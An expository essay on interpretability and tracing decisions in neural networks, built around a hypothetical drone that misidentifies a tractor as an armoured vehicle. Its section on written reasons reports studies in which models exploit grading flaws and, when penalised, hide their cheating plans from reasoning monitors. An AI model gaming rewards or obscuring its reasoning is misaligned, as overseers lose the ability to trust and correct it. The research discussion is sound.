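The smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision is easy to find in a linear model, because a computer can rank the inputs by how strongly each one pushes towards the decision and change them in that order. This ranking fails in a multilayer network because the effect of each input depends on the others. When L and B are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, L + B − 1) computes the logical operation AND, and 1 − L computes NOT. These two operations are enough to build any logic circuit, so a network can encode any logic puzzle. A method that quickly found the smallest change for every network would also quickly solve all those puzzles.

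Finding the smallest sufficient reason is even harder because it requires one search inside another. A network with 60 yes/no inputs has more than a billion billion sets of inputs to consider, and checking each set may require trying every combination of values for the remaining inputs.

The ordering depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also considered the case where only some inputs are known, and asked how many combinations of the unknown inputs would lead to a given decision. This count is easy to compute for decision diagrams, but for linear models it is in the same hard complexity class as for multilayer networks.

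### Later results

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) studied a common formula that scores a proposed change to the input by its size and by how far the resulting output is from the desired one. They proved that, unless every NP problem can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee a score even within an exponentially large factor of the best. This holds for networks with just one hidden layer. It also holds outside neural networks, for groups of decision trees whose outputs are averaged and for models that compare an input with stored examples.

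Making the network shallower may help a little. Barceló and colleagues showed that, under a plausible but unproved assumption, the minimum change is harder to find in certain 36-layer networks than in 6-layer ones. But *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that finding a small sufficient reason is hard even with one hidden layer.

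Adolfi and colleagues mainly studied circuits, which explain a decision by the network's mechanism rather than its inputs. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output for one input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding a small set of units whose removal would change a decision is also hard. They ruled out five kinds of approximation for these problems, which remained hard even for shallow networks.

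Computers can do some simpler tasks quickly, such as finding units that respond strongly to one set of pictures and weakly to another, or finding a circuit that contains at least one unit known to be essential, though it may include many superfluous ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, often finds only a circuit of this kind. That would help explain why some published circuits look right on the test data but fail elsewhere.

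*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines why it is hard to find the smallest sufficient reason for a network's decision. If a network processes each input separately and adds up the results, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, though the checking program can still be slow to answer a single query. If the network can combine inputs, even in small groups of a fixed size, the problem is as hard as for networks in general. It becomes manageable again if the groups overlap very little. This is good evidence that interactions between inputs, and not size alone, cause much of the difficulty.

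It can also be easier to explain a model's general behaviour than a single decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) used a looser kind of sufficient reason, which has to preserve the decision only with a certain probability, and considered reasons from which no input can be dropped. For a fixed collection of examples, a computer can quickly find such a reason for the model's decisions on average, even for a neural network. Finding one for an individual decision remains hard. Someone reviewing a weapon before use could benefit from the average, but an investigator in the field needs to explain a single decision, such as one about a tractor. With circuits, matching the model on all inputs is harder than matching it on one. The opposite holds here because an average over a fixed list is a much weaker requirement than agreement on every possible input.

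### What the hardness results leave open

All of these results describe the worst case. Unless most experts are wrong about NP, no fast method works for every network, but a particular detector may be easier to trace. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have some helpful internal structure, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The theorems of Artelt and colleagues apply to yes/no and similar inputs, and leave largely unexplored those on a continuous scale, which pixel brightness resembles.

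An investigator also seldom needs the smallest change. The counterfactual test on the trailer takes seconds, and a score below the threshold would be a useful finding. Artelt and colleagues note that quick methods without guarantees often produce useful explanations, and they recommend that researchers worry less about finding the best one. Guaranteeing that a change is the smallest is hard. If a manufacturer's lawyer claimed that nothing less than removing the whole trailer would have saved the tractor, that claim may be infeasible to check.

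A computer can check a small network on every possible input. With 20 yes/no inputs, there are only 1,048,576 cases. For somewhat larger networks, verification programs can prove statements about a whole range of inputs without testing each one. Hadad and colleagues used such a program on standard image networks from verification research and obtained circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the full network's when the picture changes slightly. Circuits they found by sampling failed under even tiny changes. The networks were small, so the result doesn't show that the same can be done for a weapon's detector.

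A model can be easy for a computer to analyse and still be unreadable to a person. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people mean by interpretability. A linear model with 1,228,800 weights counts as easy by that measure, but nobody could keep all those weights in mind. A decision tree with 30 levels can have over a billion endpoints, yet any one decision passes through only 30 questions, so an auditor could follow the whole path in a few minutes. But if the questions are of the form "is the red value of pixel 48,113 above 97?", the auditor will know every step of the decision and still be unable to say what object the drone misclassified as a gun.

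## Methods for tracing a decision in a finished network

If the manufacturer hands over the detector and the drone's base has kept the frame in which the tractor scored 0.71, an investigator can experiment on the detector. Most methods for doing this produce an attribution, while others help the investigator look for the mechanism inside the network. All of them work on a trained network, so nobody has to redesign the weapon to use them.

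### Covering parts of the picture

The most direct way to find out whether part of a picture mattered is to hide it and run the network again. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by sliding a grey square across each picture and recording how the classifier's output changed, to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. On the tractor frame, covering the trailer might lower the score from 0.71 to 0.52, covering the tractor's body might lower it to 0.38, and covering the mud might lower it only to 0.69. With a threshold of 0.60, hiding either the trailer or the body would have stopped the attack.

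Covering parts of the frame is harder to interpret with a detector, because it reports many boxes, and a box may shift or vanish when something is covered. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) describes D-RISE, a method that handles this problem. It covers random parts of the frame, runs the detector on what remains, and measures how similar the new boxes are to the original box, such as one around a tractor. Each random pattern is weighted by that similarity, and the weighted patterns are added together to form a heat map. The map is brightest where the picture had to stay visible for the detector to keep reporting the box. The method needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so an investigator could use it even if the network's weights stayed secret.

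HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB ran a classifier on a picture of a fishing boat. It gave 28% to "training ship", which they treat as a rather civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat". They then used the version of RISE for classifiers to make a heat map for each score. One map linked the patrol-boat score to the boat's harpoon, and the other linked the training-ship score to its rigging. They chose this picture to illustrate the method, so it can't show how often such maps help. A good follow-up would be to erase the harpoon and see whether the patrol-boat score falls.

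However, covering the trailer with a grey square differs from removing it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the score may drop because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. A grey rectangle behind a tractor might even look like an armoured hull. Painting in a plausible piece of field avoids this, but the result then depends partly on what the investigator painted.

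### Gradients and integrated gradients

Covering the frame piece by piece takes many runs of the network, while calculating a gradient takes one run forwards and one backwards. The gradient measures how fast the output would change if each number in the frame changed very slightly. Training software already calculates gradients for the weights, and the same procedure gives them for all 1,228,800 inputs at once. Plotting their sizes produces a heat map, often called a saliency map.

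Gradients understate an input's contribution when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy is integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black picture. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

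IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, i labels one input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the real picture x. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property called completeness.

The choice of baseline can change the attribution. With a black baseline, the difference between input and baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero for every completely black pixel, so those pixels receive zero attribution however the network uses them. A detector could rely heavily on black gun barrels and the attribution would not show it.

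### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a network, the players are features of the input. One imagines adding the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

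Here n is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only feature scores that meet three conditions together: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if its effect on the output grows or stays the same. A network can't accept an image with missing features, so their method, SHAP, estimates the average output when those features are unknown.

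Calculating Shapley values exactly is infeasible for individual pixels. A 100-by-100-pixel picture has 10,000 pixels, and the number of possible orders of those pixels has 35,660 digits. Practitioners therefore sample some of the orders or group pixels into patches. LIME, the method whose missing records Temel criticised, also uses patches. It hides various combinations of them and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Lundberg and Lee showed that, with the right weighting, this procedure recovers the Shapley values.

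Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, yet they can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

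### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers as well as its inputs. In a convolutional network, the common type that applies the same small set of weights across the whole picture, the later layers contain a stack of small maps. Each map records where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's cells. It then adds the weighted maps together and replaces negative totals with zero to produce a heat map. If two maps have weights of 0.8 and −0.3 and activations of 2 and 1 in a certain cell, the heat in that cell is 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3.

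The resulting maps looked much like occlusion maps and took far less computation. But they are coarse, with only 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. If such a map covered a frame 640 pixels wide, each cell would be about 46 pixels across, and a distant tractor could share a cell with its trailer. The cut-off at zero also hides anything that counted against the class.

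### The same attribution for opposite answers

Take two cues in the tractor frame. Let x₁ be 1 if the irrigation pipes are present and x₂ be 1 if there is mud, and let each be 0 otherwise. One detector attacks only if both cues are present, and another attacks if either is:

AND = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

OR = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

The frame contains both cues, so the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1.

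The Shapley calculation adds the cues one at a time. In the AND detector, the first cue adds nothing and the second adds 1. In the OR detector, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each cue a Shapley value of 0.5 in both detectors.

For integrated gradients, both inputs equal α along the path from the baseline to the frame. The AND output is flat until α = 0.5, then has a gradient of 1 for each input. The OR output has a gradient of 1 for each input until α = 0.5, then is flat. In both cases the gradient is 1 over half the path, so every cue again gets 0.5.

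| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (pipes, mud) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients (pipes, mud) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Plain gradients at the frame (pipes, mud) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Output without the pipes | 0 | 1 |
| Output without the mud | 0 | 1 |
| Output without either | 0 | 0 |

An investigator wants to know whether the pipes caused the attack. Without the pipes, a drone with the AND detector would not have attacked the tractor, but one with the OR detector still would have, because of the mud. An attribution of 0.5 for the pipes is correct for both detectors, so the investigator can't use it to answer the question. The plain gradients differ between the detectors, but someone who saw only the two zeros for OR might conclude that neither cue mattered, although together they account for the whole output.

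A single counterfactual test can also mislead. The OR detector's manufacturer could truthfully testify that the drone would have attacked without the pipes, and also that it would have attacked without the mud. Each statement seems to rule out the cue it names as a cause, but either cue was enough to trigger an attack on its own, so the manufacturer has two faults to repair. Testing all four combinations of the two cues reveals this. Ten cues would need 1,024 runs, which is still feasible, but someone has to think of the right ten.

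### Does a heat map depend on the network?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that explains the network should change as the training is erased. Maps made from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, kept producing nearly the same map, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost at once.

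In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks were useless on new pictures. Yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and integrated gradients still clearly showed its shape. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the verdict depends on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. The paper still accepted the main principle that a map which is independent of the model can't explain it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) later reran the weight test and found that, even after the entire network had been randomised, the structure of maps from LIME and a version of SHAP still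 had a correlation of about 0.86 with the originals. These methods divide the picture into patches along its visible edges, so a crisp outline of a tractor on such a map comes from the photograph. Investigators could run both randomisation tests on a weapon's detector, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them for object detectors.

Even when a network passes these tests, it may still be unclear whether a highlighted object influenced its decision. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark. The first group of networks used the watermark.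 The probability that they ranked a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture was 0.92 on pictures like those they were trained on, but fell to 0.79 when the watermark didn't help distinguish dogs from cats.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a form of SHAP. When a test picture had a watermark, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance in all three groups. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether it had been a useful or useless clue during training explained only 2% or 3%.

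The watermark may deserve some of the importance the heat maps gave it. The networks that had never seen a watermark did somewhat worse when most dogs had one, so it was affecting them. But the second group scored about 0.89 with or without watermarks, and the maps still highlighted the watermark strongly, though a network may have to detect a watermark in order to discount it. The experiments used one type of network and a simple task, but they suggest that a bright trailer with sharp edges would stand out on a heat map whether or not the detector had learned to rely on trailers.

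### Can attribution predict the effect of a change?

The AND and OR detectors share an attribution but respond differently when a cue disappears. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such pairs exist for every attribution method that is complete and that treats features separately when the model does, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If a class of models is moderately flexible, as neural networks are, then for any attribution to a feature and any way the output might respond to small changes in that feature, the class contains a model with both.

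Therefore, no rule for reading the attributions can be reliable for all such models. Suppose a rule is meant to detect whether the output depends on a certain feature. Its sensitivity is the share of models with this dependence that it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of models without it that it correctly identifies. In the worst case, the two add up to no more than 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

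Real networks might be easier to explain than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They established the right answers by rerunning the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't rule out that a heat map could correctly pick out a whole trailer.

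One recommended method is to test the network directly by running it many times. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to find out whether any small change to ten pixels would move the output by more than 1%. At a hundred runs per second, this would take less than four minutes. The method never reports a false dependency and detects over 90% of real ones, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an investigator still needs a specific question, such as whether the trailer affected the decision.

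### Choosing between maps

Different methods often produce different maps for the same decision. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they ran into this in their daily work. Choosing the most faithful map is also difficult because there are several measures of faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that they rank the same pair of explanations differently.

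The two detectors show how this can happen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two measures: comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the features that an explanation names, and sufficiency, the drop after removing everything else. A faithful explanation should have a large first drop and a small second one. Suppose the explanation is "it was the pipes". In the AND detector, removing the pipes lowers the output by 1, which is the best possible comprehensiveness, but keeping only the pipes also lowers it by 1, which is the worst possible sufficiency. In the OR detector both drops are zero, so the explanation fails on comprehensiveness and passes on sufficiency.

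In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 pictures. They ranked the methods by how often the point that each method marked as most important lay within a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM did very well on most networks but badly on one of the newer designs. A manufacturer that replaces its detector would therefore have to validate its explanation method again.

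A box is also an easy target because it often fills much of the picture. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell within the object's exact outline, no method they scored this way exceeded 60%, compared with 18% for a random map. The attribution outside the outline may still be accurate, because a network may really use the background. A common measure of faithfulness did not settle this, since its average values all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and it found no statistically significant differences between the methods. Nishankar and colleagues ran it with fewer repetitions than usual, which may partly explain the result.

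*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) found that the measured faithfulness of explanations rose with detection strength (correlations between 0.70 and 0.82). Faithfulness also differed between driving datasets for detections of similar strength. Validating explanations on confident detections in one region therefore gives little evidence that they will be faithful for a borderline detection of a tractor in another.

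*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that heat maps fail at spotting AI-generated pictures, but that several methods beat a random map when the task is to classify a clearly visible object. It argues that the fair comparison is with the best trivial map, such as one that always highlights the centre of the picture. That centre map would look excellent on a weapon that steers to keep its target in the middle of the frame.

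In *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied Shapley values to networks that recognise military vehicles, such as tanks, in radar images. The images came from MSTAR, a standard American dataset in which the background correlates with the type of vehicle, so a network can score well on tests partly by recognising the ground. Li and colleagues treated the vehicle and the background clutter as separate players and calculated the contribution of each. They found that the networks did rely on the clutter, to a degree that depended on their design. With so few players, one can check every combination, which is impractical when every pixel is a player. The method is useful for examining a detector before deployment, and other features, such as mud on a vehicle, could be added as players.

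### Explanations that someone has manipulated

Some people involved in an investigation may want the explanation to be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues mention two earlier studies that manipulated saliency maps. An enemy might alter a vehicle's paint to mislead an engineer about a detector's weak points, but the manufacturer has a better opportunity to manipulate the explanation because it controls the network.

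Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model can be built to mislead both explanation methods. The methods query a model with altered inputs, which tend to look unlike real ones, and the researchers built a model that detected the difference. It made racially biased decisions on real data but used a harmless feature on the altered inputs, so the explanations pointed to the harmless feature. A detector could similarly rely on mud in real frames and on turrets in frames altered with grey patches. Investigators can make this harder by using edits that look like real photographs and by confirming that the detector they received is the version that flew.

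### Swapping activations between two runs

Attribution shows only which parts of the image influenced the decision. To find the mechanism, researchers have to intervene inside the network, and the basic technique is activation patching. It requires two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the tractor frame and a copy with the pipes edited out.

The original gives a raw number of 0.895 and a score of 0.71. Suppose the edited copy gives −0.60 and 0.35. The investigator saves all the activations from the original run, then runs the edited copy again but replaces the activations of one small group of units with the saved values. If the raw number rises to 0.60, the replacement has restored 1.20 of the 1.495 lost through the edit, or about 80%. The score rises to 0.65, which is enough for an attack. Information about the pipes must therefore reach the output largely through this group. Repeating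 the procedure for other groups and layers shows the route the information takes.

An investigator can also patch in the other direction, by running the original frame and inserting activations from the edited copy. The results may differ between directions. If the network needs two groups of units together to decide to attack, restoring only one does not bring the attack back, but disrupting one is enough to stop it. If either group is sufficient, restoring one brings the attack back, but disrupting only one does not stop it. Investigators should therefore try both directions.

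Patching runs a counterfactual test on the network itself, so its result shows what the network does under that intervention. But it shows where information travels, not what the units represent, and mixing activations from two runs may produce a state that never occurs in flight.

### Sparse autoencoders

Units are hard to interpret partly because networks store many features as overlapping patterns across them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns. It is a second, smaller network that engineers train on the activations of the first. It converts a list of activations, a, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them:

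f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Df + c

W, D, b and c are learned numbers, and â is the reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the features:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given input, so that a short list remains. λ sets how strong the penalty is.

For example, suppose two units represent a turret as (1, 0), a trailer as (−0.5, 0.87) and a haystack as (−0.5, −0.87). A well-trained autoencoder that receives the activations (0.5, 0.87) would output a turret at strength 1, a trailer at strength 1 and no haystack. Adding the same amount to all three features would give the same activations, because the three patterns cancel out. The penalty selects the combination with the smallest total strength, which is a reasonable guess because most pictures contain few objects. People also have to name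 the features, usually by examining the pictures that activate each one most strongly. A feature labeled "gun barrel" may respond to anything long and thin.

Engineers can check how much an autoencoder misses by putting its reconstruction into the network in place of the original activations. Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, using GPT-4 and an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so even a very large autoencoder missed information that mattered a good deal to the predictions.

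Sparse autoencoders also work on image networks. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied them to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had earlier found units that respond to curves. Those units covered only some orientations. The autoencoders recovered curve features for some of the missing orientations, and split some units with mixed responses into more specific features.

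### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes a method for linking such features into an account of a single output. The method was built for language models and has four main steps.

1. **Replacement.** Engineers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate what certain layers compute. Its features stand in for the original units.
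2. **Correction.** For the input in question, they add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the real model, so that the combined calculation gives exactly the original output. They also hold fixed the pattern of attention, which determines how the model moves information between words.
3. **Graph.** With these parts fixed, each feature affects later features in a linear way, so a program can calculate the strength of every connection. The result is a graph that runs from the input through the features to the output.
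4. **Pruning and testing.** The program removes weak connections to leave a graph that people can read. Researchers then suppress or swap features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When a model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. A similar graph for the tractor might run from "long thin shape" and "boxy body" through "gun barrel" to "armoured vehicle".

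The error terms can be used to measure how complete a graph is. One score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or the original prompt rather than error terms, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Another is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid error terms. If paths through named features carry 60% of the total strength and paths through error terms carry the rest, the second score is 0.6. An investigator would then have an account of 60% of the calculation, and the decisive step could be in the other 40%.

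The published results leave a lot unexplained. Without the corrections, a replacement for one smaller model predicted the same most likely next word as the original in roughly half the cases. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain how the model produces its attention patterns.

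Researchers have begun to intervene in the models that control robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied two open models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They found internal directions related to ideas such as speed, and changed the robots' behaviour by strengthening them, both in simulation and on a real robot arm. This is good evidence that those directions influence movement. Tracing an attack by its mechanism would require far more, because it needs a complete account of why a robot made a particular movement.

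### Reasons in words

Some models can state their reasons in ordinary language, which seems a much easier way to trace a decision. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that a weapon might one day report that it had held back because there were too many civilians nearby. Designers could also program it to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB have since sketched an assistant that helps an operator identify targets through a chat and takes the rules of engagement into account.

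A network's written explanation of its decision is another output, and it may not match the calculation that produced the decision. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed two parallel routes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that found its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

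In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When they trained models in settings with a flaw in the grading, the models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. Developers have since replaced both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so the percentages may be out of date.

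Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, it learned to hide those plans and went on cheating. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that when training accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for taking shortcuts, the model discussed shortcuts less openly but did not necessarily take fewer. If a weapon's explanation must meet certain criteria before it can attack, and its developers also use those criteria in training, the weapon might learn to write acceptable explanations without changing which attacks it chooses.

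An investigator can still test a model's written reasons. If a drone attacks a muddy tractor carrying pipes and reports an "armoured vehicle with a visible gun barrel", the investigator can edit the pipes out of the image and run the model again. If the model still decides to attack and still reports a barrel, the explanation is false. If it decides not to attack, the barrel-like shape of the pipes did make a difference, but the mud, which the report never mentioned, may have been just as necessary.

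## Networks built so that their decisions can be traced

The methods for finished networks all apply to models that nobody designed to be readable. A manufacturer could instead restrict a network's structure before training so that people can follow its decisions. Such a network is interpretable by design, and the aim is traceability in the sense of mechanism.

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that steers a self-driving car with only 19 control neurons, or units. The design, called a neural circuit policy, is loosely based on the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. The US Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored part of the work.

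### Steering with 19 neurons

Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the same study, gives the layout in detail. A camera frame passes through these stages:

1. **Front end.** Five convolutional layers turn a picture of 200 × 78 pixels, or 46,800 numbers, into 32 features. This is an ordinary image network.
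2. **Sensory neurons.** There are 32 of these, one for each feature. They only pass the features on, so they don't count towards the 19.
3. **Interneurons.** Twelve neurons combine the features.
4. **Command neurons.** Six neurons combine the signals from the interneurons. They also connect to one another, which gives the network a short memory.
5. **Motor neuron.** The state of a single neuron sets how sharply the car turns.

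The wiring between these stages is sparse. Before training, a program connects each sensory neuron to a few randomly chosen interneurons and makes each connection excitatory or inhibitory with equal probability. Any interneuron left without connections then gets an average number of them. The program links the interneurons to the command neurons in the same way, then adds some random connections among the command neurons and from them to the motor neuron. Training sets the strengths of the connections but adds no new ones. The network has 253 connections, compared with 24,640 in a standard recurrent network used in the same tests, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 64 neurons.

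### The liquid time-constant equation

Each neuron follows an equation that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] x + f(x, I) A

- **x** is the neuron's state, which plays the role of its activation, and **dx/dt** is how fast the state is changing.
- **I** is the input arriving at that moment.
- **τ** is the time constant without any input. A larger τ means that the state fades towards zero more slowly.
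- **f(x, I)** is the strength of the incoming signal. It is a learned non-linear function of the input and of the states of the connected neurons.
- **A** is the value towards which the signal pulls the state.

Suppose τ is one second, A is 1, and the signal stays constant. If f = 0, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x, and the state loses about 63% of its value every second. If f = 4, it becomes dx/dt = −5x + 4. The state then approaches 0.8, where the two terms cancel, and covers about 63% of the remaining distance every 0.2 seconds. A stronger signal therefore changes both the value the state approaches and how quickly it does so. The effective time constant is τ/(1 + τf), which is called "liquid" because it varies with the input.

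Hasani, Lechner and colleagues proved that this time constant never exceeds τ and that the state stays within a fixed range, however large the input is. An auditor therefore knows every neuron's limits in advance.

In the equation for a liquid neural network, τ, A and the weights inside f stay fixed after training, and only the state x and the effective time constant vary. MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* instead describes the network's parameters as able to change over time, which would be alarming in a weapon. Replaying a decision still requires more than one frame, because the same picture can produce different commands depending on x. The investigator needs either the neurons' states just before the decision or every frame since the network started.

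### Following a steering command back

Software advances the equation in small steps, six for each camera frame in Hasani's version. At each step, a neuron's new state is a weighted average of its old state, its resting value and the values towards which its synapses pull it. An auditor can therefore write down what went into the motor neuron. With made-up numbers, one step might look like this:

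| Source | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor neuron's old state | 0.10 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Resting value | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Command neuron 1 | +1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Command neuron 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.10 |
| New state | | 10 | 0.16 |

Each contribution is the value times the weight, divided by the total weight of 10. The auditor can repeat this calculation for command neuron 1, then for the interneurons that feed it, and so trace the decision back to the sensory neurons. The auditor must also break down the old state in the same way, one step earlier. This is tedious but feasible with 19 neurons.

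The table is still an attribution, with the usual limits. It gives command neuron 2 a contribution of −0.10, but removing that neuron would change the state by 0.13, to 2.6/9 = 0.29, because its weight would also be removed from the total. The network is small enough that the auditor can run the counterfactual test directly.

To work out what the neurons do, Hasani plotted their activity along the car's route. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns. One command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns, while another handled small corrections on straight stretches. An investigator tracing a left turn might therefore start with the motor neuron, see that the "straight road" command neuron had switched off, and check whether the "left turn" interneuron had inhibited it.

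These names are based on correlation. An interneuron that is active in left turns might cause them, or it might respond to something that happens during them. Holding it at rest and driving the same bend again would help show which is true.

### Tests on the road

Hasani first compared the networks on about five hours of recorded driving around Boston. The 19-neuron neural circuit policy had an average squared error of 3.22, against 3.17 for the 64-neuron LSTM and 4.28 for a purely convolutional network with about five million parameters. These differences mean little because the errors varied widely between test sets, with standard deviations of about 4. The wiring seemed to matter, since fully connected and randomly wired versions of the neural circuit policy both had errors of about 5.2, though with similarly large variation.

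The researchers then had the networks drive a Toyota Prius on a private road. They had to retrain them first, because no network trained on public roads could handle this one, which was narrower and had no lane markings. Each network drove five laps at 16 km/h with a clean picture, and two more at each of three levels of artificial noise. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and recorded a crash. As the noise increased, the car left the road much less often with the neural circuit policy than with the other networks, including the LSTM, which had done slightly better on the recordings.

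### Tests in the air

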